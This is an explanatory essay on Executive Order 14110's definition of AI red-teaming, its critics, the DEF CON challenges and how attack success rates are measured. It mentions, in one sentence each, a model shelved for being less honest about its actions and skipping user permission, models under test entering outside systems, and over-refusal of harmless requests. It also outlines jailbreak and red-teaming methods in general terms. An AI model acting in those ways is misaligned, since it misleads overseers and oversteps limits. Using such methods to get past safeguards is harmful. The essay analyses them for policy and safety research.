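# The definition of AI red-teaming in Executive Order 14110 and its critics

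## What did the order define as AI red-teaming, and what depended on it?

Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained the first definition of "AI red-teaming" in a US presidential order. To red-team something is to attack it deliberately to find its weak points before a real enemy does. The order required companies that built the largest AI models to give the government the results of such tests, so what they had to report depended on what counted as red-teaming.

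An executive order is a written document a president uses to direct policy. *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report (Richards, 2021), explains that an order has legal effect only where the president draws on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, for the reporting requirement. The law firm Covington thought the most relevant part of the act was a provision that lets a president collect information on the industries that support national defence. A later president can generally revoke an executive order, as Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

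### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attributes the term to the US military and derives the colour from the Soviet enemy. In both accounts, a red team was a group of people playing a particular opponent.

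In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using independent evaluators who played attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same job. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red-team exercises for AI and raised the questions of what skills an attacker on AI systems would need and how the answer should inform the threat model. A threat model states which harm people fear, who would cause it, and with what access and resources.

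After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the term "red-teaming" spread faster than agreement on what it meant. In August 2023, at an event co-hosted by the White House at the hacker conference DEF CON, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make large language models (the programs behind chatbots) misbehave. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reported some experts' view that typing clever prompts into a chatbot is closer to stress testing than to a simulated break-in. CSET also warned that a testing requirement without a common definition would be "wide open for interpretation".

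The companies that did the testing had the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group backed by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) in the month of the order. The paper conceded "a lack of clarity" about the term, and its case studies show the four companies using it for different kinds of work. Microsoft had its own lawyers, engineers and policy staff test a chatbot, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals, Google DeepMind used one language model to attack another, and Anthropic brought in biosecurity experts.

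### Section 3(d), clause by clause

The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming in two sentences, but only the first half of the first sentence sets a requirement, which is that the activity be a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The rest describes usual practice. The testing happens "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI", and it is "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams' that adopt adversarial methods". A structured effort to find flaws still counts as AI red-teaming under the order without the controlled environment, the developers, the dedicated team or the adversarial methods.

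The defining terms are also broad. "Structured" implies a plan, though the drafters set no minimum, and "effort to find" implies a purpose. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, but a flaw need not involve an attacker, and the drafters' examples of both range from discriminatory outputs to mere "limitations". Under section 3(e), "AI system" covers any software, hardware or tool that operates even partly using AI, so a bank's AI-based credit-scoring program qualifies as much as a chatbot does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), from a group at Carnegie Mellon University, called red-teaming at this level of description "strikingly vague" and listed the questions it left open.

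Other parts of the order use stricter language. Section 2(a) calls for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", and the definition of a testbed, a facility for trying out technology, specifies "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". The definition of AI red-teaming in section 3(d) uses none of these adjectives. There may have been a good reason to leave them out. Anthropic's contribution to the Forum's paper described red-teaming as "presently more art than science", and requiring repeatable tests would have excluded much of what companies were then doing.

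The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, already had a much narrower definition, from computer security. Its glossary entry for *red team* describes people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's security, and sets the work in "an operational environment". The companion entry for *red team exercise* adds that the exercise reflects real-world conditions. Section 3(d) does not require permission, an adversary to imitate, or a system in use, and it describes a controlled setting as typical.

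Testers learn where to look by imitating adversaries. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), security teams base their work on realistic threat models and emulate adversaries to find the highest-risk vulnerabilities. A team asked only to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" would have no guidance on where to start.

Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy compared the two definitions soon after the order appeared. They concluded that the order's version was "clearly not limited to security", did not necessarily require adversarial attacks, and was an umbrella term for potentially many kinds of test. It arguably covered penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and automated scanning. Geiger and Chopra welcomed the attention to harms such as discrimination, but objected that the definition conflated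 different methods that cannot substitute for one another. Under the order's wording, a company could run an automated scan and truthfully report that it had red-teamed its system.

Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*, published the day after the signing, suggests that the drafters were following existing usage. It reported that the term, when applied to AI, had already expanded to any program that lets users test which prompts produce bad answers.

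### Four test cases

Suppose a company keeps a fixed list of 1,000 harmful requests, runs every new model against it and counts how often the model complies. This probably counts as red-teaming under the order's definition. It is structured testing, and the company does it to see whether the model produces harmful outputs, which the drafters included among their examples of flaws. Someone who takes "to find" to mean discovery will still object that a list of known questions only measures a known problem.

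Practitioners tended to keep the two activities apart. Microsoft's staff held weekly red-team sprints on Bing Chat and used the examples they found as "seeds" for larger measurement datasets, but said the sprints could not replace measurement. Still, the two can be hard to separate. Google DeepMind's red-teaming method, for example, produced a test set. A language model wrote about 500,000 test questions, and an automatic scorer picked out the ones that drew harmful replies.

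Whether an outsider who jailbreaks a public chatbot unasked (gets it to produce what its developer trained it to refuse) is red-teaming under the order depends on whether the testing is "structured". A hobbyist who spends a week working through known tricks and recording the results could fairly claim to be red-teaming, but someone who pastes in a single prompt for fun could not. Lack of permission makes no difference, because the order's definition describes collaboration with developers only as something that happens "often". NIST's security definition would exclude both people, since neither was authorised. Gillespie and colleagues use the term more broadly, counting hackers, volunteers and everyday users among those who do forms of red-teaming. Geiger and Chopra found any discussion of independent research "glaringly missing" from the order, and doubted whether the legal protections for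 good-faith security researchers extended to people who jailbreak chatbots.

Having experts test whether a model can help someone cause biological harm appears to fit the order's definition of red-teaming. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months on such testing with biosecurity experts. The company and the experts first defined the threat models and the tasks that would reveal a dangerous capability, and then the experts probed the model at length. The effort was clearly structured. It is less obvious that it looked for "flaws and vulnerabilities", since a model that answers a biology question correctly is arguably working as intended, but the order's examples include "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system", which covers this kind of help. Anthropic's experts worked through a secure interface, though the definition did not require containment. Anthropic's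 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models under test entered real outside systems because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

Finding a flaw by accident is not AI red-teaming under the order unless the finder was already looking for flaws. If an engineer checking a chatbot's billing notices that it shows one customer another customer's data, the discovery doesn't count, however serious the flaw, because the engineer made no "effort to find" it. If a team looking for biased answers found the same leak, the discovery would count, because section 3(d) covers a search for flaws in general.

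### What hung on the term

Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to establish guidelines that would enable developers, especially those of "dual-use foundation models", "to conduct AI red-teaming tests". Section 3(k) defines these models as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. The order's loose definition of red-teaming makes more sense given that the president left the method to NIST. It was uncertain whether NIST could supply one. A technology think tank quoted in Defense One's *Agencies get marching orders as White House issues AI-safety directive* listed red-teaming standards among the things the order called for that did not yet exist.

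Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) put obligations on companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of potential dual-use foundation models to report how those models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives. Until NIST had produced that guidance, companies had to report any red-team testing they had done on four subjects:

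- whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself

This list does not include discriminatory outputs, though section 3(d) names them among its first examples of what red teams look for. A test for bias therefore counted as AI red-teaming, but a company did not have to report it during the interim period.

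The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences. These thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department could change them. Its proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), repeated the order's definition of red-teaming almost word for word and kept the 10^26 figure. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and it acknowledged that the minimum computing threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The duty mostly concerned future models, although the Bureau had already sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning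 them.

The definition in section 3(d) also concerns flaws in an AI system, while the duty in section 4.2 concerns the performance of a model. In the order's terms, a model is one component of a system, which in a chatbot may also include an interface, filters, data and tools. The difference affects what a test finds. Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, more than 20 of its experts probed the raw GPT-4 model, and more than 50 later attacked the application with its safeguards in place and found a series of new risks. If a company tests only an application whose filters block every question about a pathogen, it has red-teamed a system but learned little about what the model would do for someone who stole it and ran it without the filters. The drafters plainly cared about that possibility, since section 3(k) counts a model as dual-use even if users receive it with safeguards attached, but they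 did not tell companies whether to test the model or the system.

They also did not require companies to test at all. For the interim period, the text clearly required companies to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it. Many readers thought testing was mandatory. Good Morning America reported that AI companies "must conduct safety tests", Defense One wrote that the order "requires red-team testing", and Covington advised its readers in similar terms. Covington's reading has some support in the sentence about the later period, which seems to assume that tests based on NIST's guidance would take place, but the section never requires them. This gave companies an incentive to test less, because they would then have less to disclose. The Bureau's proposed rule would have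 eased the problem by letting officials ask for other information on a model's safety and reliability, which might also have included flaws found by accident.

Gary Marcus, a neuroscientist and AI entrepreneur who favours stricter regulation, saw the weakness from the White House fact sheet, before he had seen the order itself. He objected in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI* that companies "only have to share results of internal testing" and could then release the product, however serious the dangers. He contrasted this with drug approval, where the regulator looks for evidence that benefits outweigh risks, and asked what would happen if scientists foresaw a risk that the company had not adequately tested. He also expected companies to argue that their products fell below the risk threshold.

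On that last point the order was tighter than he feared, since a count of operations is hard to dispute. His other concerns are supported by the text of Section 4.2, which provides for no outside review and no power to stop a release. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* confirms that the government could not block a product that did badly in its tests, but suggests that bad results might deter big institutional customers such as the Defense Department. Private buyers would have had less information, because the Bureau's proposed rule treated everything companies submitted as confidential.

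## What did the Carnegie Mellon study find?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha, Wesley Deng, Zachary Lipton and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University, came out in January 2024, three months after the order, and appeared in the proceedings of an AI ethics conference that October. The paper compared six red-teaming exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. It found that people used the term "red-teaming" for work with very different aims, testers and consequences, which makes the looseness of section 3(d) matter more than it would if they all did much the same thing.

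### What the definition left open

The group wanted to know whether red-teaming was "the stuff of policy", concrete enough to build rules around, or "the stuff of vibes". It quoted the order's definition and then listed the questions it left open. Which harmful behaviours and risks can red-teaming catch, and which should it catch? How should people organise the work, who besides the developers should take part, and with what resources? How should testers report their findings, and who deals with them? Is red-teaming enough to establish that a system is safe, and if not, what else is needed?

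Some of this is too much to expect from a definition, since the president had left the methods to NIST. Section 4.2 did name four risks, but only for the largest models, and it let the companies choose the testers. No wording could have settled whether red-teaming is enough, because that depends on what the exercises find and what they miss.

### Six exercises

The group searched published reports and news stories and chose Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, DeepMind's tests of the language model Gopher, Anthropic's tests of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the 2023 DEF CON event. Three kinds of team did the testing. Handpicked experts in fields such as national security and law tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bing Chat. Crowds tested Claude 1, for which Anthropic paid online workers, and did the testing at DEF CON, where conference attendees queued for a turn. DeepMind used a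 language model to attack Gopher.

The choice of testers affected which harms they found. Some of the paid workers, who had little time, kept returning to one kind of harm because the model produced it easily, and they may not have tried harder attacks. Experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. DeepMind's automatic method could flag only what its scorer could detect, and researchers train such scorers on existing collections of offensive dialogue, which cover only some kinds of offensive reply.

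Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the expert efforts ran for six or seven months before release. These figures overstate the contrast, because the first is one person's session and the second is the length of a whole programme. Anthropic's 150-odd hours with biosecurity experts were spread over half a year. At DEF CON, 2,244 people with 50 minutes each could have put in about 1,870 hours in total, but none of them could spend a week on one hard problem.

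Developers published examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the six cases. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from the Claude 1 exercise, OpenAI and DeepMind published a selection, and Anthropic withheld its national security findings as too sensitive. None of the six gave a full account of what the testing cost. Developers often described their fixes so vaguely that the researchers could not tell whether the fixes dealt with the problems.

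Every exercise revealed harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The researchers suspected a conflict of interest, because a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders might recommend it but usually lack the power to block one. That is plausible, but the way the researchers found their cases could also explain the result. Companies mostly write about testing when they have a product to present, so if red-teaming had persuaded a developer to drop a model in 2022, there would probably have been no report to find.

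### The survey of 104 papers

The group then sorted research papers by method. In what it called "brute force" work, people write attacks and read the replies themselves. In "brute force + AI", a model helps, usually by writing the prompts or judging the answers. In "algorithmic search", a program keeps altering a prompt until an attack succeeds. A "targeted attack" is aimed at a specific weak point, such as the training data or the model's poor performance in rarely used languages.

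It also sorted the papers by risk, using two terms of its own. A "dissentive" risk is one where people may disagree about what counts as harm and how serious it is. Examples include hate speech, bloody images and instructions for building a bomb. A "consentive" risk is one where people agree on the definition and the danger, so a properly working system should not produce the output in any context. Examples are leaks of private information or training data, insecure code, and material for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords).

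| Approach | Papers | Dissentive only | Consentive only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force + AI | 42 | 23 (55%) | 7 (17%) | 10 | 2 |
| Targeted attack | 28 | 19 (68%) | 7 (25%) | 2 | 0 |
| Brute force | 20 | 15 (75%) | 4 (20%) | 1 | 0 |
| Algorithmic search | 14 | 12 (86%) | 1 (7%) | 1 | 0 |
| All papers | 104 | 69 (66%) | 19 (18%) | 14 | 2 |

Of the 104 papers, 69 (66%) studied only dissentive risks and 19 (18%) only consentive ones. Including the 14 papers that studied both, 80% covered dissentive risks and 32% covered consentive ones. The imbalance appears in every row of the table. The group concluded that researchers had spent "undue effort" on behaviour that may be acceptable in some contexts, and that this drew attention away from behaviour that is never acceptable. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the group's earlier statement in the paper that it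 did not consider any category of red-teaming better than another.

I don't think the split can bear this weight.

The study's distinction between dissentive and consentive risks conflates two questions: whether people agree that an outcome is harmful, and whether an output is harmful regardless of who asks for it. Even the consentive examples depend on context, since security teachers need insecure code for their exercises and companies send fake phishing messages to train staff. Hardly anyone disputes that biological weapons are dangerous, but a vaccine researcher might have good reason to ask some of the same questions as a terrorist. By the reasoning that makes bomb-making dissentive, biological weapons, the first risk on the order's reporting list, would be dissentive too. The researchers did concede that real risks lie on a spectrum.

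Even if the split were sound, the count would not show that researchers had misplaced their effort. Two of the group's four main search terms were about jailbreaks. People who study jailbreaks need requests that models refuse, and the bomb question is a standard choice, so the search favoured dissentive papers. The group explains in a footnote that researchers use that question because developers say their models should not answer it, so any technique that gets an answer proves the safeguards brittle. The same technique might get the model to write a phishing message. A paper can therefore use a dissentive prompt to study a weakness that matters for both kinds of risk.

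The group's best evidence of a downside is a study by Paul Röttger and colleagues, who found that safety training had made models refuse harmless requests, such as one about buying a can of Coke. This is a good reason to worry about clumsy fixes, but it is weak evidence that researchers test for the wrong things. The group also counted the study among its 69 dissentive papers, so its tally of supposedly excessive effort includes research that identified these needless refusals.

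The survey more strongly supports a different complaint, that researchers disagree about what an attacker can do. Some assume an attacker can only type prompts. Others assume an attacker can poison the training data, or has enough computing power to search for strings of characters that defeat the safeguards. A model that withstands the first kind of attacker may fail against the others, so a company's claim that it red-teamed its model means little until it says which kind the testers imitated.

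Follow-up on reported vulnerabilities was also weak. Some researchers told OpenAI and Anthropic about the vulnerabilities they had found, but most persisted. The group called it a rare exception when OpenAI changed ChatGPT after researchers showed that it could leak training data. The researchers had notified the company 90 days before publishing, but it made the change only after they published.

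### What the group called security theater

The group said that presenting red-teaming, as public documents define it, "as a panacea for every possible risk" would "verge on security theater". Security theater means measures that make people feel protected without making them much safer, and the group took the phrase from an article about US airport screening. The paper does not dismiss red-teaming altogether, though its title, which asks whether the practice is a "silver bullet or security theater", can give that impression.

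The study called red-teaming a "valuable big-tent idea" and acknowledged that companies might be doing it effectively in private. All six models or sets of models had also gone through other evaluations, such as automatic scoring for toxic language, and in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods "seemed to miss". The word "seemed" is appropriate because developers had not published enough to compare the methods on equal terms.

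The paper has strong evidence that red-teaming cannot cover every risk. Each exercise looked at a limited set of problems, and a method that catches abusive replies may not catch phishing. The paper has less evidence that policymakers were treating red-teaming as a cure-all. The order mentioned red-teaming eight times but also called for standardised evaluations, so the paper's warning applies more to a company that cites red-teaming as proof of safety than to the order as a whole.

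### The question bank, tried on DEF CON

To make exercises easier to judge, the group drew up a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after testing. The DEF CON event is a good one to try the list on because its organisers published a lot about it.

The first questions to settle before testing are what the testers are attacking, in which version and with which safeguards. At DEF CON, participants attacked eight language models from eight developers, with the names hidden. According to the organisers' final report, reproduced in part in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. Participants were therefore attacking quite different systems without knowing it.

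The next question in the bank is about the threat model. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges, which range from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting a model to do a sum wrong. These describe unwanted outputs, but most do not specify who would cause the harm or how, and a chatbot can get a sum wrong without an attacker.

Organisers should also say what counts as success. Judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives success rates of 76% for faulty maths and 45% for legal misinformation. These figures are hard to interpret without a threshold of acceptable risk, which is another item in the bank. Some of the grading also required judgement. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers recalls lacking the cultural background to grade several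 submissions from a trial run at Howard University.

**During.** One question in the bank is whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. Participants had a laptop, a chat window and, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, 50 minutes. A determined attacker would have far more time, and probably software to automate the work. The event was better at imitating ordinary users. According to the final report, the most successful strategies, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority on a subject, were hard to tell apart from normal use.

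Participants could choose their challenges. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations and the maths task 1,668, while a task about inconsistent treatment of minority groups drew 191. AI Village describes the two most popular tasks as quite possible to complete in a single message with any of the models. This fits the Carnegie Mellon finding that crowds short of time choose tasks where success comes easily. However, the Carnegie Mellon group was wrong to say that participants at live events could complete only a single task, since the DEF CON winner had 21 submissions accepted.

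The remaining questions cover what happens after the exercise: who sees the results, who fixes the problems and who is accountable if the problems aren't fixed. The organisers and companies had agreed to wait six months before disclosing anything. The organisers then published a report and a large set of conversations, which is more than most of the other exercises produced. But they did not label the conversations by company, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether a particular developer fixed what the hackers found.

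The question bank exposes these gaps quickly, but it has no pass mark, so an organiser could complete it by honestly describing a poor exercise. The group presented it as a starting point and left the scoring to future work.

### Limits, and what has changed

The group acknowledged that it relied on public reports. Six cases, most of them from private companies, cannot represent the whole field, and the companies may have run tests they never disclosed. This weakens the claim that red-teaming is unstructured, since the companies' testing may have been more structured than outsiders could see. Public reports are still the right evidence for the complaint about poor disclosure.

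The cases are also old, covering systems from 2021 to 2023, and some of the gaps have since narrowed. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers replaced the search for single bad answers with a process for reporting flaws in one named model. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's own safety programme was responsible for responding to their reports. It judged them, paid bounties and decided on changes to the documentation.

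The Carnegie Mellon group found no exercise that gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan (2025) and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a month-long public challenge in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. The challenge gave a crowd more time, but its instructions were not open-ended because the organisers specified 44 harmful behaviours to aim for.

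The study's most outdated finding is that no red-teaming exercise had stopped a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, 2026). Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, traced the decision to concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing. The Carnegie Mellon group had feared that a company's own staff might never help stop a release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had done and at asking the user's permission before going ahead with tasks.

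The tests that Zeff describes measured alignment, or how well a model does what people would like it to do, and neither Zeff nor Jain called them red-teaming. OpenAI seems to treat alignment testing and red-teaming as separate. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, about an earlier model, mentions a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing and a separate alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The order's definition would probably have covered both.

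## What do other critics object to, and what is said in defence?

Companies as well as academics objected to the breadth of the order's definition. In December 2023 NIST asked the public for advice on its tasks under the order. The Carnegie Mellon group analysed the replies in an appendix to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Many companies and civil society organisations had told NIST that the order left red-teaming vague, and offered their own definitions.

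### "A catch-all"

Google complained that people often used the term as "a catch-all" for AI safety testing in general, which it called "confusing and potentially counter-productive". The Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives, asked for global standards and matching definitions. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wrote in its own comment that there were "few authoritative or widely recognised definitions". It asked NIST to standardise what counts as an evaluation, a red-teaming exercise or a benchmarking exercise. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a score, which lets people compare models.)

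The Carnegie Mellon group counted commenters by type but not by opinion, so its analysis can't show how common the complaint was. Some commenters also had something to sell, and the group thought small companies' replies often read like sales pitches. But Google, which would have had to undergo the tests, and Apollo, whose business is running them, both wanted a clearer term.

OpenAI, Mozilla and the Consumer Technology Association asked NIST to distinguish red-teaming a model from red-teaming the system around it. In support, OpenAI said that it red-teamed ChatGPT again when it changed the product's interface, even if the underlying model had stayed the same. If a company says only that it has red-teamed its chatbot, outsiders can't tell whether it tested the model or the system around it.

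A more ambitious remedy would bring AI red-teaming back under cybersecurity. Anusha Sinha, Keltin Grimes and five co-authors propose this in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Sinha and two of the five also worked on the Carnegie Mellon study. The paper treats AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming, whose defining feature is imitating an adversary. Real attackers go for the weakest point, whether it is in the model or in the ordinary software around it.

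Sinha and her co-authors draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported the preparatory stages that security teams go through, such as agreeing the scope or scanning for weak points. Security teams could also offer AI testers written rules of engagement and established procedures for disclosing their findings.

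Opponents of this view think that AI differs in kind from other software, and that a cybersecurity framework would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and her co-authors answer that the vulnerabilities don't differ in kind even if the systems do, and that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. This is a good argument for joint teams, but it's less convincing as an argument about the definition, because some of the flaws that matter in AI involve no attacker.

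*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the order's definition and describes a practice that fits it. OpenAI decides which questions and threat models matter, recruits outside experts to match, and chooses which version of the model they get. It gives them instructions and a format for recording their findings, then turns some of those findings into repeatable tests. When testers tried GPT-4o's speech feature, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. A team that only acted as known attackers might never have reported this, since it could happen to anyone having a normal conversation.

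A broad term also leaves room for methods to change. In 2023 most red-teamers typed prompts into chatbots. A definition limited to that activity would have fitted badly once companies released models that could speak, run code and operate other software. Ahmad and colleagues treat red-teaming as an "umbrella term" for manual, automated and mixed methods, and expect the balance between them to keep changing.

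This is a real advantage, but OpenAI's practice shows only that the definition allowed careful work, and it also allowed a quick automated scan. OpenAI had found the term awkward too. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company called for "clearer terminology" in its GPT-4 documentation and said that it used "red teamers" for several kinds of tester "for simplicity".

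### Only prompting

Researchers at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, had almost the opposite worry, that red-teaming covers too little to do what people hope it will. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, published in the same month as the order, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) argued that the method works when everyone can agree that the testers have found a flaw. Nobody disputes the result if a chatbot reveals a hidden credit card number, but testers and developers may argue over every answer when they test whether it treats people fairly, because they have never agreed on what fairness means. On this view, by including discriminatory outputs, the order had red teams look for one of the harms they are worst at judging.

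Friedler and colleagues observed another restriction at the 2023 DEF CON event. The organisers had fixed all 21 challenges in advance, so participants could find new ways to cause known failures but could not look for unforeseen kinds of failure. Some participants said that this wasn't red-teaming at all. Even an open-ended exercise, though, examines a product outside the setting where people will use it. A red team might show that a hiring program ranks one CV unfairly below another, but it couldn't show what happens to a town's job market once every large employer has bought the program. The researchers therefore wanted red-teaming to be used alongside impact assessments, external audits and public consultation.

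For the 2025 report, Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and attended three public events: DEF CON, a project in which election officials and other experts checked chatbots' answers about voting, and an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, about uses of AI in Black residents' lives. In most exercises, organisers gathered critical thinkers, gave them access to a system, invited them to make it misbehave and analysed the results. Participants usually tried to cause misbehaviour by sending prompts, by hand or automatically.

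Interviewees with a security background found this inadequate. One, whom the researchers call Will, said that much AI red-teaming was a scan for ordinary problems that developers should have caught before release, whereas "red teams are for the stuff you haven't considered". Another, Ryan, wanted to know who had built a model, what it would connect to, and whether someone could secretly replace it on a public download site, none of which testers could learn by prompting the model.

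Majumdar and colleagues would widen the practice furthest. They want red teams to examine seven stages in the life of an AI system, from the first idea to its retirement. A team would start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and finish by checking what happens to the stored data. The stages are a sensible list of things somebody should think about, but a red team that reviewed them all would be hard to distinguish from a risk department. Majumdar and colleagues also don't test whether their proposal catches more problems than current practice, and they admit that it would be hard to coordinate.

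Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, are more concerned with the people who do the testing. They compare red-teaming with the early days of content moderation, when social media staff followed the rule "Feel bad? Take it down" and engineers decided by instinct what counted as harm. Silicon Valley engineers were unlike most of their users, so the platforms underestimated the abuse that women and minorities received. AI companies that rely on their own staff to decide what to test for could repeat the mistake.

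Red-teaming can also harm the testers. A red-teamer may have to think like a sex trafficker or a terrorist for days at a time, and Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own ethics. Their evidence comes mostly from other jobs, such as content moderation, where workers have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers have hardly studied red-teamers. The DEF CON organisers took it as a good sign that nobody used the therapists on call, but Gillespie and colleagues reply that people who need help often don't ask for it. OpenAI accepts the general point, and its paper by Ahmad and colleagues lists psychological harm among the risks of red-teaming and recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

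Practitioners reasonably defend their reliance on prompting by saying that older methods don't work well on these models. The people Singh and colleagues interviewed said that a generative model accepts almost any input, that nobody fully knows what is in its training data, and that customers use it for purposes its developers never considered. One of them, Jasmine, said red-teaming was there "to make up for the fact that we don't have very good evaluation". In that situation, it is useful to have a person who can follow up a strange answer. But prompting is a narrow method, and this becomes a problem when a company or government acts as if it had covered everything.

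### Can it be too broad and too narrow?

Google and Apollo objected that the order's definition of red-teaming was too broad, while Data & Society and Majumdar and colleagues mostly objected that red-teaming in practice leaves too much out. These complaints are compatible, and the broad definition is part of the reason for the narrow practice. A company could satisfy the definition with almost any structured search for flaws, and prompting was the cheapest kind to organise.

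The proposed solutions are harder to reconcile. Sinha and her co-authors would tie red-teaming to imitating adversaries, while Majumdar and colleagues would extend it to management decisions, many of which don't involve an adversary. Both groups admire security practice and want testers to look beyond the model, but a regulator couldn't put both proposals in the same definition.

Data & Society's position changed between its two publications, which share several authors. In 2023 Friedler and colleagues treated red-teaming as a limited tool and called for others alongside it. In 2025 Singh and colleagues wanted red-teaming itself to cover the organisations that build models and the societies that use them. The earlier advice is more useful for writing rules. If a law separately requires a security test, a bias audit and an impact assessment, a company that has done only one can't claim to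 have done the rest.

### What a success rate means

Companies and researchers often report red-teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that got a model to misbehave. In the Microsoft paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates often cannot show which model is safer or which attack is stronger, because they may count different things.

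If an attack works in 10% of independent tries, a tester who counts every try will report a success rate of 10%. Another tester, using the same attack on the same model, might make ten tries at each harmful request and record a success if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so this tester will report about 65%. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

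The average can also hide a difference between models. Imagine that testers send each of two models the same ten harmful requests:

| | How often the requests work | Rate per try | Rate if ten tries count as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | All ten work 10% of the time | 10% | 65% |
| Model B | One always works, nine never do | 10% | 10% |

Someone who tries a single request once is equally likely to succeed against either model, but a patient attacker will eventually succeed with every request against model A and with only one against model B. Both ways of counting are valid, but a tester has to choose between them according to the threat model, and the rates mean little to a reader who doesn't know which one the tester chose.

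Published research has confused the two. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that compared two jailbreaks on the same Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers got the 89% figure by generating 392 responses to each request and using a scoring program to pick the most promising one, but they generated only one response to each request for the 31% figure. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

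The Microsoft team then took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and sent each one, without a jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, with the model set to vary its answers widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88% on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of attempts.

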